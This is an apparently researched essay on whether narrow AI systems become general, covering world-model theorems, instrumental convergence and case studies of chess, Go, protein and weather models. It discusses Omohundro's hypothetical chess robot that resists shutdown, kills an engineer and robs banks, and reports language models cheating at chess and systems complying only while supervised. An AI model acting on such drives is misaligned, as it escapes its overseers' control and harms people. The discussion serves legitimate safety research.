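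The 2024 theorem does not have this weakness. One of its interventions can make the flood certain, and the system must then have low regret in the flooded hospital, however rare floods are. But the theorem therefore assumes that the system copes with floods, and with every other local change to anything that affects its results. Someone who thinks a narrow scheduler will always need a manager's help in a flood can accept the theorem, since it would not apply to that scheduler.

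### How much a single goal requires

The 2025 theorem is about systems that can pursue many goals, while a typical narrow system has one. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much information a policy that is optimal for a single goal reveals about its environment. They assume that the system sees the full state and that all possible environments are equally likely beforehand. If the environment has n states and m actions (n no longer stands for depth), the policy reveals exactly n log₂ m bits for any goal that gives more reward in some states than in others.

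For an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits. A full description of the environment takes 1,900 separate probabilities. Writing down which of the five actions to take in each of the 20 states also takes about 46 bits, so a system that is perfect at one job in one unchanging environment may contain no more information about that environment than a list of instructions would.

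Richens and colleagues proved that if a system only has to achieve goals with its next action, nobody can extract any useful bound on the transition probabilities from its policy. Such a system only has to know which action is most likely to work, and that is the same action whether two options have chances of 90% and 80% or 2% and 1%. A fraud detector that scores one payment at a time has roughly this kind of task, as long as conditions stay the same.

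If conditions change, the 2024 theorem applies to the fraud detector, since it also concerns a single goal and a single decision. Low regret then requires a causal model because the system has to succeed in so many altered environments. So a system with a narrow goal may still need a detailed model of its domain, depending on how varied the conditions are in which people expect it to work.

Even then, the model can leave a lot out. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici et al., 2026) proved that agents that can carry out a set of intended actions, such as picking up a block, must have a *partial* world model. This model covers the situations in which those actions achieve their intended results. A robot arm needs to predict what happens if it closes its gripper when a block is within reach, but not when the block is across the room. In experiments with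 simulated tabletop robots, agents that planned with a partial model considered fewer options and earned higher rewards than agents that planned with a full one.

### From a world model to general intelligence

Richens and Everitt also proved a converse of their theorem, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies for any goal defined over the same variables. A scheduler that was trained only to reduce waiting times but had low regret under every distributional shift would contain the information needed to reduce costs instead, or to decide which ward to close. They suggest that this could explain how general competence arises from narrow training objectives. Richens and colleagues go further and suggest that some sets of simple tasks would teach an agent enough about the world to generalise, in principle, to any task.

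However, "any task" here means any task in the same environment. The causal model covers only the variables that affect the system's results. A model of one hospital would include its lifts and nurses, but not the law on rent rises, or even the colour of the hospital's walls if that made no difference to the schedule. A system that can achieve new goals in a familiar hospital is flexible in one sense, but step 3 of the argument needs machinery that also works outside the hospital. If we enlarged the environment to include everything, the theorem would show only that a system able to cope with changes to everything has a model of everything, which few people would dispute.

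Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves that a world model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. A table listing the best action for every state, history and goal up to some depth would meet every condition of the theorem, and a tester could extract accurate transition probabilities from it, but it would do no reasoning. Such a table would be too big to build for a hospital, but that is the compression argument, not a consequence of the theorem.

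This distinction matters when the goal is new. A tester can pose thousands of bets to the system, solve the resulting equations to recover its world model, and then use that model to plan. The system may be unable to do any of this itself. If its policy accepts only the goals it was built for, someone else has to extract the information its behaviour contains about other goals. Richens and Everitt see this as an opportunity for people, who could learn from systems competent in domains that humans don't understand.

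Even a perfect model of this sort can't support some kinds of reasoning. Nayebi proved that knowing exactly what each action tends to lead to does not, in general, answer counterfactual questions, such as whether a patient who died after one treatment would have lived after another. Hospitals have to ask such questions after an accident. Richens and colleagues point out that coping with new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. If two things always change in the same step, a system can plan perfectly well without its policy showing which one causes the other. The difference appears only when an intervention changes one of them alone.

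### When people are among the variables

In these theorems, people are variables like any other. Suppose a hospital runs worse when nurses walk out, and its scheduler has low regret under every intervention on the causes of a walkout. Then the scheduler's policy must contain information about how cancelled leave, pay and workload affect how many nurses walk out. Ceriscioli and Mohan's extension matters here because the nurses respond to the schedule itself. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025) has a similar example, in which a self-driving car's choice of lane affects the traffic and so the behaviour of other drivers.

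This supports part of step 2, since a system can't handle people well across all these changes without information about how they will react. But the information may be very coarse. If the only variable for the nurses is how many walk out, a table of that number for each level of cancelled leave and pay could be enough. That table wouldn't help predict how tenants will react to a rent rise. To force the scheduler to learn more, a tester would have to require good schedules under interventions on what the nurses believe, such as all of them hearing a false rumour that their ward will close. The theorem would then guarantee that the scheduler has information about rumours and walkouts in this hospital, but not about tenants.

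The theorems' assumptions are also harder to meet when the environment includes people. The 2025 theorem requires transition probabilities that never change, but nurses who accept cancelled leave once may refuse the third time. A modeller can fix this by making past cancellations part of the state, though this adds many more states. People also do things that nobody had listed as possible, which is harder to fix. If the nurses form a new union, the environment gains a variable, and Richens and Everitt list a change in the set of variables as a shift that interventions do not naturally represent.

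A scheduler also can't see what people intend. Cifuentes extended the 2025 theorem to environments that the agent can see only partly or not at all, but the test goals in this extension refer to the true, hidden states, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. The policy that does best on these tests mostly moves at random after its first action. If the goals instead refer only to what the agent observes, it may not need to know the hidden part of the world. For example, if the hospital judges a scheduler only by how many nurses turn up, the scheduler might do well without any information about their reasons.

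The system would need memory if the same observation called for different responses. On the first morning, forty absences look the same whether the cause is flu or a strike. Cancelling leave helps with the flu but may make the strike worse. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) covers cases like this, in which nobody tells the system which conditions it is in. It proves that if two sets of conditions lead to the same state but require different actions there, a system that is close enough to optimal in both must remember something different in each.

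They tested this in a small grid world where a corridor leads to a fork. The agent's goal is to reach the end of either the upper or the lower arm, but in half of the cases the "up" and "down" controls are secretly swapped. An agent with no memory succeeded only 19% of the time, worse than the 50% expected from picking an arm at random, because it often stalled at the fork or went back down the corridor until time ran out. Agents with memory succeeded 75 to 88% of the time. When these agents first reached the fork, the researchers could not tell from their internal states whether the controls were swapped. Once an agent had tried an arm and come back, they could tell with at least 97% accuracy. The best of the agents with memory remembered only three steps, and it only had to work out whether two controls were swapped.

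## Would a narrow goal lead a system to want general abilities?

The theorems about world models concern what a system must already contain if it performs well. According to a different argument, a system that lacks a useful ability may set out to acquire it. An instrumental subgoal is a goal that a system pursues because it helps achieve another goal. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that very different final goals lead to many of the same instrumental subgoals. If these include broad knowledge and skills, a system with a narrow goal might make itself general to achieve that goal.

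Here, a system "wants" something if it chooses actions because it predicts they will bring that thing about. The word doesn't imply that the system has feelings.

### The chess robot

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, built the argument around an imaginary chess-playing robot. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that AI systems with harmless goals can still behave harmfully unless people design them carefully. A later version, *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), describes the robot in more detail. The robot's only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players.

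A chess-playing robot can't win games while it is unplugged, so it will try to stop people from unplugging it. If it expects an engineer to keep trying, it will look for a way to stop the engineer permanently, even by murder, because nothing in its goal counts against that. It will also keep copies of its data in several places in case it loses one. If someone tries to add checkers to its goal, it will resist because it would then play less chess.

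The robot can also do better by acquiring resources. It needs computing power to run its algorithms, which it could get by breaking into computers. It could rob banks for money to buy chess books and hire tutors. A better search algorithm would take effort to find only once but would help in every later game. Eventually the robot would want to redesign itself completely, which would require an accurate model of its own design and goals. Omohundro compares the result to "a paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess".

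Omohundro calls these tendencies drives, and thinks a system will act on them unless something explicitly counteracts them. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) states each drive as a conditional. For example, if your goal is to play good chess and more resources would help, you should try to get more resources. This reasoning barely depends on chess, since more resources would also help a system whose goal was to cure a disease or schedule a hospital.

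Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, doubted that designers could prevent self-improvement by forbidding it. If they stopped a robot from changing its own code, it could build a second system to run the improved calculations, or add a new layer of software on top of the original code.

### Cognitive enhancement

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that many kinds of intelligent agent would try to improve their own reasoning, which he called "cognitive enhancement". Better reasoning tends to produce better decisions, which make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, whatever that is. Agents would tend to value information for similar reasons.

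We can calculate the value of information in simple cases. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the river will flood a hospital tomorrow. The hospital's scheduler loses 20 points if it cancels the ground-floor operations, and 100 if it goes ahead with them and there is a flood. Without a forecast, it should go ahead, with an average loss of 10 points. With a perfect forecast, it would cancel only if a flood was coming, with an average loss of 2. The forecast is therefore worth 8 points. A scheduler that could get one by giving up 5 points should do so, even though the weather isn't part of its goal.

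But Bostrom points out that information has no value if it can't change any decision. The scheduler has a reason to learn about the river but not about medieval poetry. Bostrom also says that an agent may prefer less knowledge and intelligence if they take up too much time or storage, and that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for its own knowledge. A scheduler that can phone a manager is in roughly that position. Bostrom's example from nature is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. He expects enhancement to be extremely valuable in the special case where an agent has fairly unbounded goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence.

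Enhancement can also be narrow. The chess robot would gain more from getting better at judging positions than from learning medicine. It needs to understand other fields mainly to get money, hardware or safety. So most of the pressure to develop general abilities comes from the robot's other subgoals, which bring it into contact with people.

### A planning tool that recommends itself

One way to avoid a robot like this would be to build a tool that only suggests plans for people to carry out. In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong argues that this may not be enough. A good plan makes the best use of everything its user controls, including the tool. If the tool is intelligent enough, the best plan for almost any goal may be to turn it into an agent that pursues the goal itself. This wouldn't have to be explicit in the plan, which could turn the tool into an agent as a side effect,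 or lead people to consult the tool constantly and do whatever it recommends.

One reader objected that a tool told to do a limited task and stop will stop, just as Google Maps gives a route to the town the user asked for. The reply was that a tool can suggest one plan and stop, but that plan can still be to turn the tool into an agent. A defender of the argument conceded that a toy example of this was easy to construct, and that the real question was how far it generalises.

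Becoming an agent would not make the tool general, though. A thermostat acts without asking anyone, and all it does is control the heating.

### Counting goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of the convergence argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. In a toy case that shows the main idea, a robot has two buttons. The left one shuts it down permanently, and the right one lets it choose a library, a garden or a kitchen, where it will stay forever. The robot chooses among these four outcomes based only on their rewards.

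If we draw the four rewards independently at random, each outcome is equally likely to be the best. Three of them are behind the right button, so pressing it is the best action three times in four. With 99 rooms instead of three, it would be the best action 99 times in 100.

Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a given state as, roughly, the best result it can get from there, averaged over the rewards it might have. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, being shut down scores 0.5. A choice of three rooms scores 0.75, the average of the highest of three such numbers. So the right button gives the robot more power, and pressing it is the better choice for most possible goals.

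The theorems compare different ways of assigning the same rewards to outcomes, so they do not depend on random draws. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. The 10 goes to shutdown in 6 of these and to one of the rooms in the other 18. Turner and colleagues proved that in environments with the right symmetries, at least as many assignments favour the action with more options as favour the alternative. Their examples include the video game Pac-Man, in which a player who dies can reach only the "game over" state, while a living player can reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, though most look nothing like the game's actual scoring.

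These results cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can see in full. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended them to many decision-makers that are not optimal. The decision-maker only needs to be retargetable, which means roughly that changing its parameters can direct it towards different outcomes.

However, the right button gives the robot access to more rooms, not more skills. To apply the theorems to general abilities, we have to assume that learning a new skill lets the agent reach outcomes it otherwise couldn't. That is often true, but learning also takes time, and the toy case includes no such drawback.

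### From possible goals to trained systems

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks these arguments confuse what would be useful to an agent with what it will pursue. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he says that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Omohundro's robot robs banks because Omohundro gave it one goal and nothing to weigh against it.

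Thorstad also objects to estimating probabilities by counting goals. Suppose he meets an old lady who wants to cross the street. He could help, rob, blackmail or murder her, and he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. As in the toy case, 18 of the 24 ways to reassign these values would favour one of the three crimes. But his upbringing made some assignments far more likely than others, so he doesn't have a 75% chance of committing a crime, nor was he lucky to end up with the values he has. Thorstad expects training to make some assignments far more likely than others in AI systems too.

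In another of Thorstad's examples, designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like count sheep and can never leave. If we replace shutdown in the toy case with nine ways of counting sheep, nine of the twelve outcomes are behind the left button, so pressing it is best three times in four. If this would work on real agents, the danger is easy to fix. But if it would fail because a sophisticated agent would see that all nine outcomes are much the same, then counting outcomes is also a poor way to predict what agents will do about shutdown.

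Turner and colleagues acknowledge part of this objection. They say that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) reply more directly in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. Training rewards are compatible with many goals because they don't settle how an agent should rank outcomes that never arose in training. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns one of these goals. Under some further simplifying assumptions, they prove that it is likely to avoid shutdown when it faces the choice in a new situation.

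This answers Thorstad only if training does little to determine how a system ranks new outcomes. A small network trained only on mazes may have learned nothing that applies to other situations. A language model's training includes a lot of text about robbery and murder, so it is likely to affect how the model treats a new opportunity to commit either.

### Which subgoals converge?

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a system's goals are random, but disputes what follows from that. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires we know nothing about. If Sia only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, improving its own mind or developing new technology would just delay the milk. Similarly, Gallow is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money.

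Gallow finds that random desires bias Sia towards three kinds of choice: those that leave less to chance, those that preserve its desires, and those that lead to more choices later. He finds no such bias towards survival, resources, technology or cognitive enhancement as such. If anything, he thinks, enhancement leaves more to chance, since Sia can't know what it will choose once it is more intelligent. The biases he does find can be weak. In one illustration with three options, the most favoured has about a 38% chance of being chosen, compared with 33% under an even split.

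Gallow's claim about the toy case is compatible with that of Turner's group. In any pair of the four outcomes, each is equally likely to be the better one, so no complete plan has an advantage over another, but three of the four plans begin with the right button. Whether most good plans also begin with self-improvement depends on what the system gives up for it and how long the benefits last. Suppose an upgrade stops the robot from playing for 10 hours and then lets it win 10% more games per hour. This increases its total wins only if it has more than 110 hours left when the upgrade starts. Omohundro's robot, whose goal is to win as many games as it can, would probably take the upgrade, but a scheduler whose goal covers only tonight's rota would not.

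*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) partly defends convergence against both critics. Tarsney argues that power is a convergent subgoal in a precise sense, but that this may not help much with predictions, because we often can't say which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. For example, whether an agent should choose a factory or a newspaper depends on what it wants to do. Convergence is more predictive if an agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, because an agent that could bring about any outcome could achieve its goal, whatever that goal was.

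*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes even goal preservation, which Gallow accepts. It argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that has dropped a goal isn't failing to pursue anything it still wants. The case for cognitive enhancement is therefore weaker than Bostrom's list suggests. It looks strongest for an agent with an open-ended goal, plenty of time and no expert to ask.

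### What the robot must already know

Even if all the disputed subgoals do converge, the chess robot can't want a tutor unless it represents a good deal besides chess. It has to know that some people teach chess and expect to be paid, and it needs some idea of how to get money. It also has to represent itself as a player whose results depend on abilities that lessons could improve. To act on this knowledge, it needs something like a telephone or a bank account.

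An ordinary chess engine represents positions and legal moves. More computing power only lets it search more positions, and none of them will contain a tutor, because no legal move leads to one.

So the argument assumes a fairly general agent, with broad knowledge and a broad range of actions, and concludes that it would behave dangerously if given a narrow goal. That may be a good reason to worry about general agents, but it doesn't show that a narrow system becomes general. Omohundro and Bostrom are open about this assumption. In his talk, Omohundro requires a system to have some ability to model the future effects of its actions, and Bostrom mainly discusses a hypothetical superintelligence that reasons far better than any human.

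Armstrong's argument has the same gap. In the comments, a reader suggested that a tool would need to be able to model its own internal details and possible changes to them before it could recommend turning itself into an agent. A route planner whose plans consist only of roads can't make such a recommendation. A tool that can't model itself might even propose a plan that accidentally destroyed it.

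The objection still allows a weaker conclusion, that instrumental subgoals could widen a system that already has some breadth. The scheduler that buys a flood forecast is a very small example, though its designers had to make the purchase one of its options. A scheduler built from a language model, with an email account and a budget, could find options that nobody had listed. It might ask a supplier for more computing time or write to the nurses' union to ask about a strike. Each new source of information could reveal further options.

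Even a system with broad abilities may not seek more of them. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes a range of systems that all keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. They range from an ordinary thermostat, to one that also controls the windows, to a system that pays for research and builds a mining empire to keep the temperature right. Grace argues that a system can push reliably towards a goal without taking every opportunity to advance it. For instance, a robot might keep a house tidy by following a huge number of if-then rules, none of which leads it to consider improving itself.

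### Could training do the selecting?

A defender of the argument can reply that the system doesn't have to want anything. Animals evolved better eyes without planning to, because those that saw better left more descendants. Training might favour networks with broad abilities if those abilities earn more reward, just as it may favour general-purpose search in a varied environment. In this version of the argument, a chess network needs no concept of a tutor, because its developers supply the extra computing power and practice games.

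This avoids the presupposition objection, but it turns the argument into the claim about training pressure, with the same limits. Training can strengthen an ability only if the ability affects results in training. A chess network with some knowledge of banking would win no more practice games than one without it, because the games don't involve banking. Any capacity the network used for banking would be unavailable for chess. Self-improvement as a subgoal has the same problem if the network's only outputs are chess moves.

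*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective (2022)* argues that training would reinforce goals that lead to power-seeking. A system with such goals would do what its supervisors wanted as long as it expected them to penalise anything else. This behaviour would earn high rewards, which would strengthen the goals behind it. But the argument applies to systems at the level of AGI, which already understand supervisors, penalties and the difference between training and deployment. It concerns which goals a general system might acquire, and does not explain how a narrow system would become general.

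### Chess engines and language models

Chess engines have for many years played better than any person, but none has tried to get money or tutors, or to stop anyone from switching it off. If a narrow goal and great skill were enough to produce Omohundro's subgoals, these engines should be among the first systems to have them.

General models given narrow tasks have behaved differently. In 2025, Palisade Research reported that some language models told to win at chess tried to cheat by interfering with the game. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, did this without being nudged to cheat.

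Thorstad has some evidence on the other side. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and explained why this would be wrong. However, a chatbot's answer about an imaginary case is weak evidence about what a model will do when it can act, which is what the chess study tested.

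We would expect this contrast with chess engines if the presupposition objection is right. The language models already had broad knowledge from their training text, not from the chess task, and they could do more than make legal moves. This matters for plans that would ban general AI but allow narrow tools, because a general system can be given a narrow job. A chess program built on a language model starts out with much of the knowledge of money, people and computers that Omohundro had to imagine for his robot.

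## Have programs that surpass people in one field become general?

In the 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any programs able to beat everyone at chess would be "programs of general intelligence", not just chess players. He thought one of them might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Davis, who quotes the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, remembers finding this far-fetched even at the time.

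In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. It searched around 200 million positions a second, scored them with rules its engineers had built in, and could do nothing but play chess. Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* quotes Hofstadter's later reaction, "so what?" He thought Deep Blue's play revealed nothing about how Kasparov understands a chessboard. He may be right, but Deep Blue still refuted his 1979 prediction, which applied the necessity reading to chess.

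DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) is a stronger counterexample, because it learned to play instead of following its engineers' rules. In this type of training, as Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, a neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who will win, and a search uses both to look ahead. Training then adjusts the network to match the search's choices and the results of the games, so the next search starts from better suggestions. AlphaZero went from random moves to superhuman chess by playing millions of games against itself. The method was fairly general, since DeepMind also used it for Go and shogi (Japanese chess), but it trained a new network for each game, and each network played only that game.

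### Look-ahead inside a chess network

These programs' behaviour doesn't show whether they contain a general component, because on Ruthenis's argument a specialised system could contain one that has little effect on what it does. Chess programs seem likely to have one, since chess rewards planning. Researchers have looked for planning in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero.

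In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues switched off Leela's search and studied only the network that suggests moves. The network alone has a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess, which few people reach. The researchers tested whether it only recognises moves that look good or also works out what will happen next.

The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker network didn't. In one of them, White has to move a knight to g6, where a pawn must capture it, and White's rook then moves to h4 and gives checkmate. If the network looks ahead, it should represent the rook's move to h4 before White has moved the knight.

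The network keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could change one square at a time. They made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original position, but replaced its numbers for a single square with those from the altered position. Replacing the numbers for the square where White's *second* move would land made Leela less likely to choose the correct first move, with an average effect equivalent to a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. For the most damaging of the squares not directly involved, the effect was equivalent to a drop from 50% to 37%.

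Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal numbers, to predict the player's second move. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of the network with random parameters. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, though its look-ahead behavior varies a lot with the position.

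So training on chess alone produced more than a collection of heuristics. This supports Wentworth's view that training can produce search, although Jenner and colleagues warn that chess may favour look-ahead more than most tasks do.

The network still uses heuristics, however, and they sometimes override its look-ahead. Sandmann and colleagues worked out which move the same network would have chosen if it had stopped at each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 hard puzzles, it found the winning move partway through and then replaced it with a worse one, even though its look-ahead was working normally. About 87% of these puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network ended up with a move that neither captured anything nor gave check. When the researchers weakened its preference for safe play, it solved 72% of the puzzles. That preference is sensible in most positions, since giving up a queen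 is usually a mistake, but it can fail in edge cases within chess, such as these puzzles.

### Planning in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets on a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to play Sokoban without giving it a simulator of the game or a planning algorithm. They then trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The agent extended these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and dropped routes that turned out to be blocked. Its plans improved when the researchers made it stand still for five steps before moving.

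To test whether the agent acted on these plans, the researchers edited them. They built levels with a short and a long route to the boxes, then changed the agent's internal numbers so that they represented the long route as the plan. The agent took the long route and solved the level 90 to 99% of the time, depending on which layer they edited. Random edits of a similar size had this effect about 30% of the time. When the researchers edited a box's planned route instead of the agent's own, the edits succeeded 56 to 81% of the time, compared with 4 to 32% for random edits.

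Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, partly worked out how a Sokoban-playing network plans. The connections that extend a plan encode how each action changes a position on the grid. This is part of a world model, and the network learned it by practicing one game.

### Does the planning work outside the game?

Leela's network takes only chess positions as input, so researchers can't test it on a task like planning a hospital evacuation, but they can test how far its kind of skill extends by changing the game.

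In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a different network to copy the moves of Stockfish, a leading chess engine. Their network is only about as good as a typical Lichess player. They tested it on two chess variants that were not in its training data. Chess960 shuffles the pieces on each player's back row at the start. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all the pawns.

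The network had learned the rules better than the strategy. It made legal moves 99% of the time in Chess960 and 96% of the time in Horde. In tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it finished third out of six at ordinary chess, fifth at Chess960 and last at Horde. It still won 76 of its 250 Horde games as Black, where winning required capturing pawns instead of giving checkmate. The researchers also tried positions with up to 15 white knights. The network moved legally 90% of the time, but it chose Stockfish's preferred move only 2% of the time.

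On Lichess, the same network's Chess960 rating was about as high as its rating for ordinary chess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also depend on memorised openings, so shuffling the starting pieces hurts them too. A smaller network in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) did worse, with ratings of 2054 at ordinary chess and 1539 at Chess960.

A conventional engine has less trouble with a shuffled start, because its search works from any position. But ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde, because Black's aim isn't checkmate. The researchers had to use a version that programmers had adapted for variants. Stockfish's search is retargetable in Wentworth's sense, but only after a person has specified the new target.

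The studies of the networks' internals give a further reason to doubt that this planning would transfer. Jenner and colleagues found 78 components in Leela's network that follow the moves of particular pieces: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. When they blocked the components for the piece that makes the player's second move, the network's confidence in the right first move fell sharply in 60% of puzzles. Leela seems to plan ahead partly with components that represent chess moves, and the Sokoban network with components that represent pushes on a grid. If someone connected either network to a hospital's records, those components would have no chess moves or pushes to represent.

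The Sokoban agent adapted to levels with extra boxes and to walls that appeared or vanished partway through. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in agents of the same design that played Mini PacMan, a simplified arcade game. So this design can learn to plan in at least two games, but that doesn't mean an agent trained on one could plan in the other. The researchers say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

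This is evidence against step 3 of the argument, which claims that the machinery also works outside the domain. Training pressure produced planning, as the argument's supporters would expect, but the planning was built from components specific to the domain.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

KataGo, a superhuman Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself, has at least one edge case left, even though Go has fixed rules, like chess. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained a program purely to beat KataGo. It wins by luring KataGo into building a ring of connected stones, then surrounding the ring and capturing it. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it can no longer save it. The trick can work even when KataGo's search uses ten million steps for each move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it and beat several superhuman programs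 without a computer's help.

KataGo's developers added examples of the attack to its training. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a retrained attacker still won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. In February 2024, KataGo's main developer added positions from the newer attacks. Another attacker, which builds a bigger, oblong ring, then won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 steps for each move. The attackers won less often than they had against the original KataGo, so the extra training probably narrowed the range of attacks that work.

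This case offers some support for the necessity reading. Step 1 seems to hold even in a closed domain, and a person who plays far worse than KataGo can see that the ring is in danger, perhaps because people can stop and reason about an unfamiliar shape. But KataGo lacks something specific to Go, a reliable way to judge whether a certain shape of group will survive. A better method would have to work for rings of every size, so it would be more general than KataGo's current one, though it wouldn't have to work for anything besides Go.

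Whether KataGo is "capable enough" also depends on what the phrase means. KataGo is capable enough, and not general, if the standard is beating every professional in ordinary games. If the standard is having no weakness that an opponent can exploit, KataGo doesn't meet it, and we can't tell from its example what a program without weaknesses would need.

### What AlphaFold has learned

AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its amino acid sequence and scores how reliable those positions are. It also uses the sequences of related proteins, because two places in the chain that tend to mutate together across species probably touch in the folded protein. AlphaFold 3 predicts how several molecules, such as a protein and a drug, fit together. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports that, on a standard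 benchmark, AlphaFold 3 placed the smaller molecule within 0.2 nanometres of its true position 80.5% of the time, and 93.2% of the time when told where on the protein the molecule binds. A conventional physics-based program given the same information manages about 60%.

A system this accurate might have learned the physics of how atoms attract and repel each other, which would be useful well beyond proteins. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested this by altering proteins. One of the proteins binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, and positively charged parts of its binding site hold the negatively charged ATP in place. The researchers replaced every amino acid in the site with glycine, the smallest one, which removed nearly everything that held the ATP. AlphaFold 3 and three similar models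 still predicted that the ATP would bind in the same place.

In a harsher test, the researchers filled the site with a bulky amino acid that left no room for ATP. Two of the four models still placed ATP entirely inside the site, and some predictions had overlapping atoms. The researchers then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes with three kinds of changes meant to disrupt binding. For each kind, AlphaFold 3 left the smaller molecule in place in more than half of the cases it had originally predicted correctly.

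The models' predictions partly reflected chemistry. When the researchers altered a sugar molecule step by step so that it should no longer bind, one model moved it out of the binding site after the first change, and AlphaFold 3 did so gradually. But a model that had learned the physics should not have needed so many changes. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* also found that accuracy depends strongly on how similar a complex is to the training data.

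These results count against the necessity reading because the models reached very high accuracy without fully learning even the general principles of their own field. That incomplete learning is a drawback for drug designers, who often need predictions for molecules unlike any studied before.

### Weather models and record extremes

AI weather models take the state of the atmosphere on a global grid and predict its state a few hours later. They make longer forecasts by feeding each prediction back in as the next input. On average, they now match or beat the best conventional models, which solve equations for how air, heat and moisture move. But the most important forecasts are often of storms and heatwaves with few precedents.

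In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained a model called FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015, but removed all the data that contained strong tropical cyclones, roughly those in Categories 3 to 5. They then used it to forecast 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. As a control, they trained other copies after removing the same amount of data at random.

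Both versions forecast ordinary weather equally well. The control did fairly well on the Category 5 storms, but the version trained without strong cyclones failed on them. Hurricane Lee in 2023 is a typical example. Lower air pressure at a cyclone's centre means a stronger storm, and Lee's central pressure fell below 970 hectopascals. Almost all of the control's forecasts reached that level. The other version predicted that Lee would weaken at first, and its forecasts never fell below 980. When it started from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken towards the strengths in that data.

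The model did better when the researchers removed strong cyclones from only one ocean. A model trained without strong cyclones in the western Pacific could still predict that storms there would intensify, apparently because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere. But strong storms outside the tropics, which the training data always included, didn't help. They can have equally low pressure, but different physical processes drive them. So the model could apply what it had learned to a new place, but not to a new strength or a different kind of storm.

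Dubai's record rainfall in April 2024 is a real case of this pattern. According to Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, the AI model GraphCast predicted it well, possibly because similar extremes had occurred in other regions.

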